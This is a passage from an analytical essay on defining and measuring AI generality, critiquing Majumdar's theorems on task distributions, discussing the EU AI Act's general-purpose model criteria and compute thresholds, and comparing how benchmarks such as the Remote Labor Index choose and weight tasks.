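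Goldfeder and colleagues could also reply that Gemini is specialised internally. They say that a broad system might match a specialist if it "internally recovers specialization", for instance by sending different inputs to different groups of parameters, as many large models do. If that exception is allowed, it is hard to think of a result that would count against them, because any general-purpose model that beats a specialist can be described as a bundle of specialists. That description may well be accurate, and useful to an engineer, but anyone deciding whether to treat the model as narrow or general needs to know what the whole model can do.

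## Majumdar's theorems that generality depends on the task distribution

To judge what a whole system can do, an evaluator has to choose tasks, weights, a way of scoring and a budget. In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar builds all four into the definition of AGI. He never calls a system an AGI outright. He writes

$$\text{AGI}(A \mid \mathcal{T}, \mu, \Pi, B)$$

which means that system *A* is an AGI relative to a family of tasks 𝒯, a distribution μ that weights them, a performance measure Π and a budget *B*. The same system can qualify under one choice of these four and not under another.

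To qualify, a system has to satisfy nine axioms. The first is *breadth*:

$$\Pr_{\tau\sim\mu}\big(\Pi(\tau,A;B)\ge\theta\big)\;\ge\;1-\delta$$

Here τ is a task drawn according to the weights, θ is the pass mark and δ is the tolerated failure rate. With θ = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the system must score at least 0.7 on tasks that carry at least 90% of the weight. The other eight axioms are:

| Axiom | What the system must do |
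| --- | --- |
| Adaptivity | Reach the pass mark on nearly all tasks after a limited amount of practice |
| Transfer | Beat, by a set margin, the same design without experience of earlier tasks |
| Compositionality | Usually manage two tasks combined if it can manage each alone, with moderately more resources |
| Robustness | Lose little performance on most tasks when someone alters them in permitted ways |
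| Autonomy | Pass nearly all tasks that people state only as high-level goals |
| Tool use | Score higher on average, by a set margin, with tools than without |
| Calibration | Report confidence that matches how often it succeeds |
| Constraint adherence | Break safety rules or other constraints on at most a small share of tasks |

Two of these axioms can exclude a strong system because they require improvement by a fixed margin. Suppose the margin for tool use is 0.05. A system that averages 0.97 without tools can gain at most 0.03 from them, so it doesn't qualify as an AGI, while one that goes from 0.60 to 0.80 meets the requirement. The transfer axiom can likewise exclude a design that learns everything well from scratch. Majumdar includes it to rule out collections of unrelated skills, but a fixed margin is a clumsy way to do that. His main theorems rely mostly on breadth, so they don't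 depend on this flaw.

### Two distributions, two verdicts

By Theorem 6.1, a system can be an AGI under one task distribution and not under another. The proof uses a system that does well on one task and badly on a second, with the pass mark set between the two scores. The two distributions put all their weight on the first and second task, respectively. The chess engine from the first section, for example, has perfect breadth if only chess counts and none if only translation counts.

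This is correct for breadth, but when only one task counts, breadth just means being able to do that task, and transfer means having practised it before. Hardly anyone would call that a test of generality. The proof also doesn't cover some of the other axioms, since choosing a pass mark can't make a system well calibrated.

The theorem doesn't depend on such extreme distributions, though. Suppose a system passes 100 office tasks and fails 100 laboratory tasks, and δ is 0.1. Two evaluators each use more than 100 tasks in total, drawn from both fields. The first gives equal weight to all the office tasks and ten of the laboratory tasks. The system fails 10 out of 110, or 9%, so it has breadth. The second gives equal weight to all 200 tasks, and the system fails half of them, so it lacks breadth.

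Majumdar also makes a stronger claim, Proposition 5.1, which is false for breadth. According to this proposition, once evaluators may choose between at least two distributions, no definition that leaves out the weights can always agree with his. Suppose there are two tasks, evaluators may weight them 50–50 or 60–40, and δ is again 0.1. Each task always carries more than 10% of the weight, so a system has breadth exactly when it passes both. The definition "passes both tasks" therefore always agrees with Majumdar's, even though it leaves out the weights.

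The mistake in the proof is to assume that a verdict must change whenever the average score changes. An average can change a lot without crossing the pass mark, so evaluators who use different weights may still reach the same verdict. Whether they do depends on the system and on which weights they might reasonably choose.

None of these arguments uses the no-free-lunch theorem. Majumdar cites it when he rejects defining AGI as the ability to learn any task, but his results about weights are arithmetic and would apply equally to a device that doesn't learn, such as a pocket calculator.

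### How far the weights have to move

In Theorem 6.2, Majumdar takes the same small fraction of weight from every task and moves it to one task that the system fails. He concludes that "arbitrarily small" changes of this kind can make a system lose its status as an AGI. But his proof moves more than δ, the tolerated failure rate, so that the failed task alone exceeds the limit. With δ = 0.10, that is more than a tenth of the total weight.

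The true tipping point depends on how close the system already is to the limit. Let *f* be the share of the weight on tasks it currently fails. If an evaluator moves a share *s* to a failed task, the old failures shrink to (1 − *s*)*f* and the new one adds *s*. Breadth fails when

$$(1-s)f+s>\delta,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad s>\frac{\delta-f}{1-f}$$

The table gives this threshold for δ = 0.10. The last column shows how many failed tasks an evaluator would have to add to a set of 1,000 tasks, with all tasks weighted equally.

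| Current failure rate | Share of weight that must move (more than) | Failed tasks to add |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.100 | 112 |
| 0.02 | 0.082 | 89 |
| 0.05 | 0.053 | 56 |
| 0.099 | 0.001 | 2 |

Majumdar's figure of δ is exact only for a system that currently fails no tasks. A tiny change is enough only when the system is already almost at its failure limit.

The calculation also guarantees that moving δ − *f* or less of the weight between tasks cannot break the axiom, because breaking it requires raising the weight on failed tasks from *f* to more than δ. If δ is 10% and a system has a failure rate of 2%, any redistribution of up to 8% of the weight leaves the verdict unchanged. (The table's figure is slightly higher because taking weight from every task also takes some from those the system already fails.) An evaluator could report this margin along with the verdict.

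The theorem also uses the worst possible shift, in which all the shifted weight goes to a task the system fails. If the new tasks were instead just harder, and the system failed 30% of them, the result would be less extreme. With an original failure rate of 2%, the new tasks would need more than (0.10 − 0.02)/(0.30 − 0.02), or about 29% of the total weight, to break the axiom. New tasks with a failure rate of 10% or less could never break it.

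Theorem 6.5, on robustness, contains a similar slip. Under the theorem, a system isn't robust if an alteration seriously harms its performance on any tasks with positive weight. But the robustness axiom allows a limited share of such tasks. If the limit is 10% and an alteration seriously harms performance on 3% of tasks, the system still satisfies the axiom.

### Testing and certifying

Majumdar also argues that no finite test can reliably decide whether a system is an AGI under every possible distribution. He writes that in the worst case, such a test does no better than a coin toss. His proof compares a distribution on which the system has breadth with one that puts slightly more than δ of the weight on a task the system fails.

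These two are often easy to tell apart. Suppose the system fails no tasks under the first distribution and 11% of tasks under the second. An evaluator who draws 50 tasks from the second has a 99.7% chance of seeing at least one failure, but will never see one when drawing from the first. The conclusion is nearly right for borderline cases, since 50 tasks are too few to distinguish a failure rate of 10% from one of 10.01%. Opinion polls have the same limitation, but people still find them useful when the result isn't close.

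Majumdar bases another theorem on Rice's theorem, according to which no program can always decide from another program's code whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. He infers that no program can correctly certify, for every system, whether it is an AGI, and that no AGI can certify itself. He therefore calls plans for self-improvement ill-posed if they depend on such a certificate.

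Rice's theorem depends on programs being able to run forever, whereas Majumdar's definition includes a budget. If the budget limits time and the list of tasks is finite, a certifier can run the system on each task, stop it when time is up and calculate the result from the scores. This might be too slow to be practical, but Rice's theorem doesn't rule it out.

### The worst-case score

Theorem 6.4 has the title "No Distribution-Independent AGI". In the notation of the first section, it states that for a finite list of tasks

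$$\min_{w}\sum_t w(t)\,P(A,t)\;=\;\min_t P(A,t)$$

The lowest average a system can get under any weighting of the tasks is its score on its worst task. This is because a weighted average can't be lower than the lowest score in it, and putting all the weight on the worst task makes the average equal to that score.

A definition of AGI can require a fixed average score under all distributions at once, although Majumdar concludes that none can. The theorem shows how to write one, because a system averages at least 0.5 under every distribution exactly when it scores at least 0.5 on every task. The definition can therefore require 0.5 on every task, and no evaluator has to choose a distribution. The all-rounder, with 0.5 for chess, 0.8 for translation and 0.6 for rain, meets this standard, and the chess engine doesn't.

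Splitting chess into openings, middlegames and endgames changed which system had the higher average. It can't change a system's worst score if the system is equally good at all three parts, which is another advantage of using the worst score instead of the average.

The worst score is a very harsh measure, however. A system that is perfect at 999 tasks but fails completely at one gets 0, so it ranks below a system that scores 0.01 on everything. Majumdar objects to worst-case measures because adding one adversarial task can ruin the result. That is a good reason not to rely on the worst score alone, but the score still depends only on which tasks are on the list and how the system does on them, not on how the tasks are weighted.

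A milder version limits each task to at most half the weight. The all-rounder's lowest possible average then rises to 0.55, with half the weight on chess and half on rain. Majumdar allows such restrictions, but someone then has to defend them.

Majumdar also calls it a category error to predict when AGI will arrive, because such predictions usually don't specify a task distribution. He is right that many are too vague to check. But a forecast that some system will score at least 0.7 on each of 200 listed tasks by 2030 is clear without any task weights.

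### When one system dominates another

Evaluators often want to know which of two systems is more general, not whether either deserves a label. They can sometimes answer this without agreeing on weights. Suppose a company improves the all-rounder:

| System | Chess | Translation | Rain | Average, equal weights | Average, weights 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | Average, only rain counts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
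| Chess engine | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Old all-rounder | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| New all-rounder | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.60 |

The new all-rounder dominates the old one, because it is better at chess and translation and equally good at forecasting rain. No choice of weights can put the old one ahead. The difference between the averages of any two systems *A* and *B* is

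$$G(A)-G(B)=\sum_t w(t)\,\big[P(A,t)-P(B,t)\big]$$

If *A* dominates *B*, no term in this sum is negative, so *A*'s average is at least as high as *B*'s. It is strictly higher if any weight falls on a task where *A* is better. But if *B* is better at even one task, an evaluator can put all the weight on that task and rank *B* first. Therefore, all weightings agree on the ranking, allowing for ties, exactly when one system dominates the other.

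This is an exception to the claim that generality is always relative to a distribution, because the new all-rounder is more general than the old one on these tasks whatever the weights. The comparison still depends on the list of tasks, since the old system might be better at one that isn't listed, such as handwriting recognition. How either all-rounder compares with the chess engine also depends on the weights, because the engine beats both when chess has most of the weight.

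If one system dominates another, it passes every task that the other passes. So if the dominated system meets Majumdar's breadth axiom, the dominant one does too, whatever the weights and the pass mark. This doesn't hold for his full definition of AGI, because of the tool-use axiom. A system can fail to be an AGI because it gains too little from tools, while another system qualifies even though the first dominates it both with and without tools.

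Dhar and colleagues instead use a measure based on how tightly a system's successes cluster along the difficulty scale, and they call it stable when the distribution of tasks changes. Changing the weight of each difficulty level has no effect on it, but the weights within a level still matter. If half the tasks at every level are chess and half are translation, the chess engine's success rate is 50%, and if chess makes up 80%, it is 80%. The measure can also contradict dominance, since it rates a system that solves everything up to difficulty 2 below one that stops at difficulty 1.

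Strict dominance becomes rare as the list of tasks grows, since one exception rules it out. Suppose a new system has a 99% chance of beating the old one on each task, independently of the others. With 100 tasks, the chance that it beats the old one on all of them is 37%. With 1,000 tasks, the chance is about one in 23,000.

A few exceptions need not matter much, however. Suppose the new system leads by at least *g* on every task except some that carry a share *e* of the weight. Even if it scores 0 on all the exceptions and the old system scores 1, the new system has the higher average as long as

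$$(1-e)\,g>e,\qquad\text{or}\qquad e<\frac{g}{1+g}$$

With a lead of 0.2, the new system ranks first under every weighting that gives the exceptions less than a sixth of the total. Evaluators who disagree about weights could then check whether any of them wants to give those tasks a sixth or more.

### Why learners can't dominate over all problems

Under the no-free-lunch theorem, all learners have the same total performance across every logically possible problem, so none can dominate another across all of them, but one may do so on a smaller set. In Wolpert's search version of the theorem, an algorithm's total performance on any set of problems equals a constant minus its total on all the remaining problems, and the constant is the same for every algorithm. An algorithm that outperforms another on the set therefore does worse on the remaining problems by the same amount.

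The three breakfasts work the same way. Suppose the cook never changes the taste two days in a row, which excludes the histories TNT and NTN. Of the remaining six, "same as yesterday" makes two fewer mistakes than "opposite of yesterday" in each of TTT and NNN and the same number in the other four, so it dominates. It makes two more mistakes in each of the excluded histories, which exactly cancels the gain. An eater who is sure the cook follows this rule can ignore the excluded histories and doesn't need to know how likely each of the other six is.

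Some comparisons still require weights. On the same six histories, "always tasty" beats "same as yesterday" in NTT but loses to it in TNN and NNN.

Shortening the list of problems also doesn't help if the remaining set is closed under permutation, because all search algorithms still tie. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, show that a randomly chosen distribution over problems has zero probability of producing such a tie. They joke that breaking the tie offers only the possibility of a "Free Appetizer".

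Sroka (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization*, compared all 24 fixed orders of trying four inputs. The orders tied over the 16 possible ways of making each input good or bad, but their rankings changed on new benchmarks built by adding and subtracting these functions. For one order to dominate another, meaning that it is sometimes faster and never slower, the benchmark needs a more specific kind of structure. Suppose the inputs are oven settings, and the second is never good unless the first is good too. This excludes four of the 16 functions. On the other 12, trying the first setting and then the second finds a good setting one try sooner in four cases, and never later, than trying the second and then the first, if the remaining settings are tried in the same order. Knowing how the two settings are related is enough to choose the better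 of these orders, without knowing how likely each function is.

Whether one method can dominate another over all problems also depends on how the evaluator counts success. Dominance is possible for the endless sequences that Belot considers, where a method succeeds if it makes no more mistakes after some point. For example, one method always forecasts "tasty", and another forecasts "bad" until the first tasty bowl arrives and "tasty" from then on. The first method succeeds only if every bowl is tasty after some point. The second succeeds in all those cases too, and also if every bowl is bad. It may make more mistakes early on, but any finite number is allowed. If the evaluator instead counts every mistake over three breakfasts, the two methods tie, with 12 mistakes each across the eight possible histories.

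## The EU AI Act's test of "significant generality"

The European Union's AI Act classifies each model separately as general-purpose or not, so regulators can't decide whether a model qualifies by checking whether it dominates another. Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one with "significant generality" that is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks". Developers must also be able to build the model into a variety of other products. Models used only for research, development or prototyping don't count until they reach the market.

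The Act's test resembles Majumdar's breadth axiom without the numbers. "Competently" implies a pass mark, and "a wide range" implies a set of tasks and some share of them that the model must pass, but the Act specifies none of these.

A company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must document it, give information to firms that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. It has further duties if the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), a computer's basic arithmetic steps. These duties apply only to general-purpose models, so a company offering a specialist system trained with 10²⁶ FLOP has none of them, although other parts of the Act may apply to particular uses, such as in medical devices.

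### From the recitals to a threshold

Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law. Under Recital 97, the definition should rest on what a model can do, mainly its generality and its ability to perform many distinct tasks, which largely repeats Article 3(63). Under Recital 98, a model with at least a billion parameters "should be considered" general if its developer trained it on a large amount of data using self-supervised learning. Recital 99 gives large generative models as a typical example of a general-purpose model because they can flexibly produce text, audio, images or video.

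The European Commission, which enforces these rules, followed the last two recitals. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, published on 18 July 2025, it decided that a precise list of tasks was "not feasible". Instead, it considers a model general-purpose if training took more than 10²³ FLOP and the model can generate either language (text, including computer code, or audio) or images or video from text.

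For many language models, a company can estimate the training compute as

$$C\approx 6\,P\,D$$

where *P* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, counting repeats. A model with a billion parameters reaches 10²³ FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens. The company's estimate may be off by 30%, so a model reported at 8 × 10²² FLOP could really be slightly over the threshold.

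The Commission based the threshold on eight existing models, but for two of them it doesn't quite match recital 98. One has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which should make it general under the recital, but its training compute of 7.5 × 10²² FLOP is below the threshold. The other has only 600 million parameters, too few for the recital, but passes the threshold because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens.

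The April 2025 draft set the threshold at 10²² FLOP. The Commission raised it tenfold because the smaller models in its original sample came from universities and non-profits, and it thought these models unrepresentative of those the Act should cover. *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two versions by the law firm Orrick, also notes that the draft presumed a model over the threshold to be general-purpose unless its provider showed otherwise, whereas the final version treats the threshold only as an "indicative criterion".

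The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the criterion as "not an absolute rule". In exceptional cases, a model can meet it but not be general-purpose because it can't competently perform a wide range of tasks, or fail to meet it but still be general-purpose because it can.

### Nine models that are too narrow

The guidelines give nine examples of models that fall outside the definition. They exclude each one on the assumption that it can competently do only a narrow set of tasks.

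| What the model does | Training compute (FLOP) | Does it meet the criterion? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transcribes speech | 10²⁴ | Yes |
| Generates speech from text | 10²⁴ | Yes |
| Increases the resolution of images | 10²⁴ | Yes |
| Fills in damaged or missing parts of images | 10²⁴ | Yes |
| Generates music from text prompts, including lyrics | 10²⁴ | Yes |
| Generates sound effects and poor-quality speech | 10²⁴ | Yes |
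| Plays chess or video games | 10²⁴ | No, wrong kind of output |
| Models weather or physical systems | 10²⁴ | No, wrong kind of output |
| Generates text, but can't do a wide range of tasks | 10²² | No, too little compute |

In six of the nine cases, the model meets the criterion for "general-purpose", but the Commission decides that it isn't general-purpose because its set of tasks is narrow. The Commission presumably picked the examples to illustrate exceptions, so they don't show that the criterion is usually wrong. But it doesn't explain how to tell a narrow set of tasks from a wide one.

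The criterion is also a little loose. It refers to images generated from text, but the Commission treats a model that sharpens photographs, which starts from an image, as meeting the criterion and then excludes it as too narrow.

The examples imply a way of counting tasks. A transcription model can be useful to courts, hospitals and newsrooms, but the Commission treats transcription as narrow wherever people use it. It also puts all video games in one narrow set, even though a racing game and a strategy game require different skills. But it says text-to-image models can be general because their wide range of visual outputs suits many distinct tasks. A music generator can produce lullabies, film scores and advertising jingles, yet the Commission counts music generation as narrow and doesn't explain the difference.

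So the test contains an implicit task distribution. It puts most of the weight on tasks that a model can do by producing language, and some on making pictures and videos. The Commission's reason for favoring language is that models can use it to "communicate, store knowledge, and reason", and that no other kind of output gives them such a wide range of abilities. This reasoning is plausible for office work, but the test gives little weight to physical skills. A robot-control model that could cook, clean and lay bricks would fail the output requirement and could qualify only as an exception.

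The criterion also doesn't require anyone to test the model on a sample of tasks. A company can apply it before its model has any capabilities, using only the planned amount of compute and the intended output. However, in the European Parliament briefing *AI Act* (2025), Tristan Marcelin writes that the law regulates general-purpose models "according to their capabilities".

### Why the Commission uses proxies

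The Commission admits that compute is an "imperfect proxy" for generality. It wanted a measure that was simple to check because many companies, some of them small, have to work out whether the rules apply to them. Compute combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in one number, which a company can estimate without running any tests. According to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines*, the Commission's AI Office considered benchmarks "too immature" to classify models reliably. The final guidelines leave open using them later.

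Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, show what measuring generality might involve. Their study was written for the Commission's Joint Research Centre but doesn't represent the Commission's position. They start from 14 cognitive abilities and keep four:

- attention and search
- comprehension and expression
- learning and abstraction
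- quantitative and logical reasoning

They leave out others, including planning, navigation and social interaction, and acknowledge that "a different selection may be defensible".

The method rates more than 16,000 test questions by how much of each ability they demand. A model's score for an ability is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. An evaluator can then average the scores and set a pass mark. The study gives averages for 15 language models, all of them now old, and the number that pass depends heavily on the mark:

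| Required average | Models that pass, out of 15 |
| --- | --- |
| 3.5 | 8 |
| 4.0 | 4 |
| 4.5 | 1 |

Burden and colleagues think a threshold of 4.0 fits what people intuitively consider general-purpose, and they give GPT-4o, long the standard model in ChatGPT, as an example. But GPT-4o averages 3.90 in their table, just below the threshold, and GPT-3.5-Turbo, an earlier ChatGPT model, averages only 2.30. A threshold that excludes a chatbot used for so many purposes seems too strict for the AI Act, whose recitals describe large generative models as the typical case.

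The results partly support using compute as a proxy. Within a family of language models, larger models generally scored higher. Size was a less reliable guide between families. A model from the Chinese company DeepSeek with 7 billion parameters averaged 3.68, slightly more than a Llama model from Meta with 90 billion. DeepSeek had *distilled* its model, which means training it on the outputs of a much larger one. Under the guidelines, the compute used to train the larger model doesn't count towards the smaller one's total, so a distilled model can be more capable than its compute suggests.

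Compute is an even weaker guide to generality when the comparison includes specialists. It measures how much calculation went into training, and a company can use 10²⁴ FLOP to train a weather model as easily as a conversational one. The output requirement excludes some specialists, and the exception for narrow models is needed to exclude the rest.

Measurement would be expensive, though. Burden and colleagues want to calibrate their scale so that about one person in 1,000 can answer a question at level 3. Checking level 5 directly would mean testing around 100,000 people, so they suggest extrapolating from easier questions. Their method also depends on a chosen set of tasks, but a critic can see which abilities count and recalculate the result with different weights.

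An easy first check based on compute and output is reasonable, especially for ordinary chatbots. The guidelines' more serious weakness is that they provide no second test for the exceptions. Lawyers at DLA Piper similarly complain in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) that "significant generality" remains undefined.

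### A biology model, a table predictor and a mathematics prover

Suppose a company trains a model with 10 billion parameters on DNA and protein sequences, using 10²⁴ FLOP. During training, the model fills in hidden parts of the sequences. Afterwards, it can design enzymes, propose antibodies and predict which mutations cause disease.

The biology model outputs protein sequences as strings of letters, and the guidelines don't specify whether these count as language. They probably don't, because the Commission chose language for its usefulness in communicating and reasoning, and protein sequences are not very useful for either. The biology model would then be in the same position as the weather model. The Commission treats modelling "weather patterns or physical systems" as one narrow set of tasks, so it might treat biology the same way.

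Read literally, however, Recital 98 would make the model general, because it has more than a billion parameters and the company trained it by self-supervision on a large amount of data. Article 3(63) doesn't resolve the conflict, since designing an enzyme and diagnosing a mutation could be two distinct tasks or two uses of one skill.

If the company also trains the model on scientific papers until it can answer a wide range of questions in English, the Commission would probably call it general-purpose, even if its ability to design proteins hasn't changed. The model now generates language, was trained with enough compute and does more kinds of tasks.

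The table predictor TabPFN is easier to classify under the guidelines. Even if its eight graphics cards had run at the full speed of the fastest chip in the Commission's examples, the *Nature* version's two weeks of training would have used just under 10²² FLOP. Generating its synthetic tables doesn't add to this total, because only calculations that directly update the model's parameters count toward this threshold. TabPFN also doesn't output language, so it fails both parts of the criterion.

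TabPFN could still qualify as an exception. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, summarises general-purpose models in *General-purpose AI models* as ones that people can deploy for various purposes. TabPFN fits that description, with published applications in many fields, but so does a transcription model, which the Commission excludes. That example suggests the Commission counts types of task instead of fields, which would make TabPFN narrow. A court could read "distinct tasks" differently.

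A mathematics prover can write its proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. These proofs are code, which counts as text, so a prover trained with 10²⁴ FLOP meets the criterion. Its developer could argue that proving theorems is one narrow task, like transcription. Someone else could reply that proofs are also useful for checking software and cryptography, and that the prover needs different methods for different branches of mathematics. The guidelines have no example close enough to settle whether such a prover is general.

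Whether the prover counts as general may depend as much on how it was developed as on what it can do. In an earlier Q&A, the European Commission said that a model can be general even if its developers have tuned it for a specific task. Under the guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with its first large training run, and later training by the same company doesn't create a new model. A chatbot that its own developer turns into a prover is therefore still legally the same model. If a different company turns the chatbot into a prover, it takes on the duties of a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute.

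A prover trained from scratch on formal proofs has no such history, so the company has to classify it by what it can do. Two provers that solve the same problems could therefore have different legal status. The company with the converted chatbot might avoid having its model classified as general-purpose by showing that it has lost nearly all its other abilities, but the guidelines don't cover that case.

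### Who decides, and how the test can change

The company that provides a model first decides whether it is general-purpose. The company must notify the Commission if a general-purpose model reaches the systemic-risk threshold, but this duty doesn't cover narrow models. A company that wrongly classifies its model as narrow might therefore attract no attention until the AI Office asks questions or a firm that builds on the model complains.

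Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, require a company to withdraw a model from the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions and use its formal powers if those fail.

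The guidelines describe how the Commission will enforce the law, but they aren't binding on companies. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the law authoritatively. A company could argue in court that its model is narrow despite meeting the criterion, and the court could reject the Commission's way of counting tasks.

Some parts of the test are easier to change than others. The Commission can amend or withdraw its guidelines, including the 10²³ threshold and the list of outputs, without a vote in the European Parliament. It can adjust the systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ through a *delegated act*, a legal measure that the AI Act authorises it to adopt. Changing Article 3(63) itself requires new legislation.

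Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, raised questions about the law's enforceability, democratic legitimacy and ability to keep up with technology. They wrote before the guidelines existed, but the guidelines' later revision gives some support to their point about legitimacy. Although the Commission consulted the public and the member states, it could exclude a whole range of models by raising the threshold tenfold between the draft and the final version.

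The EU has since amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026. The new law delays rules for high-risk systems and bans AI systems for making sexual images of people without their consent. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* explains that the law also gives the AI Office sole oversight of AI systems that providers build on their own general-purpose models. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists no change to the definition of a general-purpose model, and at the end of July still gave 10²³ FLOP as the threshold.

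Enforcement has started with information requests, and the AI Office sent its first formal ones on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November, the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Those inquiries are unlikely to clarify where the boundary lies, since hardly anyone doubts that the models behind ChatGPT and Claude are general-purpose.

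## Who picks the tasks when a specialist system is classified

In November 2026, someone could have cited test results to argue either that the best AI models were general or that they were not. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, and the five best answered 96% to 98% correctly. Two weeks earlier, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, which measures the share of real freelance projects that an AI completes at least as well as a human professional did.

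A single model's scores can differ even more. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. OpenAI also reports 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, in which models operate a computer. Anthropic's table lists the same model at about 21% on the Remote Labor Index. All these figures can be correct, because different people chose the tasks for different reasons.

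### How the test designers chose

Kelly and colleagues at Google built their exam around elementary mistakes by leading models, starting from widely shared social-media posts about them. They sorted such mistakes into 23 abilities and wrote new questions for each. A question qualified only if at least one of five existing models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. Reviewers also had to agree that the question was simple, that people could answer it without expertise, and that a failure by a leading model would be shocking.

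The number of questions per ability also determines how much each ability counts in a plain average over questions. There are 52 questions on following strict instructions and 8 on reasoning about cause and effect, so the former counts 6.5 times as much. Analogical reasoning was on the original list but ended up with no questions.

Choosing test questions that certain models get wrong can distort comparisons between those models and others. Suppose three models each independently fail a random 10% of 1,000 easy questions. A designer tests two of them and keeps every question that at least one of the two fails, which leaves about 190. Those two models now each get only 47% right, while the third, which is no better, still gets 90%. Kelly and colleagues reduced this problem by using a panel of five models from three companies, but any model outside the panel may still have an advantage.

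Humanity's Last Exam, an older test of expert knowledge, excluded any question that a leading AI model could answer, so low scores at its launch were partly a result of the selection (University of Sydney, 2026). *HumanSightBench* (2026) instead establishes that people can do its visual tasks, without considering how models perform. Models still show consistent weaknesses on its 2,876 questions, and these can't be explained by selecting questions that models had failed.

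The scoring rule also affects the result. When Kelly and colleagues required models to answer correctly every time across repeated attempts and close variants of a question, the average for the top five fell to 85.8%. Some drop is unavoidable under such a rule, because a model with a 97% chance of answering each question correctly has only an 89% chance of getting four in a row if its errors are independent. Someone choosing a homework helper might care more about the higher score, while someone automating payments might care more about the lower one.

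To build the *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) started from the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a website where people hire freelancers. They removed categories that require physical labour, that take a long time to evaluate or that their web-based system couldn't display. The last rule excluded back-end software development, although models were already relatively good at software. That left 43 categories, and the 240 projects in the final set cover 23. The choice of projects also depended on which freelancers would sell copies of their old work, for an average of $41 per project.

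Mazeika and colleagues offer two ways of weighting the same projects. The headline figure, the *automation rate*, counts each project equally. *Dollars earned* weights each project by what the human professional charged. The projects were worth $143,991 in total, so a $10,000 project carries about 7% of the weight by price but only 0.4% in the automation rate. A model that completes many cheap projects and no expensive ones would look much better by automation rate than by dollars earned.

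The index also requires a budget, as Majumdar's definition of generality does. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports in *AI打工大排行* (2026) that evaluators in July allowed Claude Fable 5 to spend up to $150 per project and other models only $50, because Fable's computation cost more per word. Fable 5 scored 16.1% and the runner-up 8.3%. The gap might have been smaller if every model had had the same budget.

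Hendrycks and colleagues took their tasks from psychology instead of a labour market. In *A Definition of AGI* (October 2025), they define AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They list ten abilities, including knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and visual processing, and weight each at 10% to reward breadth. Physical skills don't count. GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, scored 57%.

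Three of the ten abilities concern memory: holding information in mind, storing it for later and retrieving it. GPT-5 did badly on these. If memory counted as one of eight equally weighted abilities, GPT-5's score would be 65%. The psychological theory behind the list gives a reason to separate the three, but it describes how abilities vary among people and may not be the best way to divide up what a machine can do.

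Dan Hendrycks also helped create the Remote Labor Index, so the two measures don't differ because rival groups made them. Mazeika and colleagues explain that the list of abilities represents one well-educated person, while the index represents a market that combines the skills of many specialists. No freelancer on Upwork could do all 240 projects in the index, and a model that matched a well-educated adult on all ten abilities might still fail most of the projects.

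Anyone who uses these models also has to choose which tasks to judge them by. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, recommends Fable 5.2 for long or difficult tasks, but thinks that for most purposes it isn't noticeably better than Claude Opus 5.5, which scores about half as high on the Remote Labor Index. The research organisation Epoch AI tried six models on its own work, and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard it expects of employees. Two of those models lead Epoch's own capabilities index. For Epoch as an employer, its own work is clearly the better test, but that work would be a strange basis for a law.

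### Three systems under three sets of weights

An invented example shows how much of this disagreement carries over into a classification. Suppose a regulator scores three systems on four tasks:

| System | Chess | Biology | Software | Writing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chess engine | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Biology model | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Coding agent | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

The regulator calls a system general if its weighted average is at least 0.5. One adviser suggests equal weights. Another wants the weights to reflect how people spend their working time, and proposes 0.05 for biology, 0.25 for software, 0.70 for writing and zero for chess. A third is worried about engineered diseases and cyberattacks, and proposes 0.7 for biology, 0.3 for software and zero for writing and chess.

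| System | Equal weights | Work weights | Hazard weights | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chess engine | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0–0.25 |
| Biology model | 0.275 | 0.14 | 0.66 | 0.14–0.66 |
| Coding agent | 0.55 | 0.665 | 0.55 | 0.55–0.665 |

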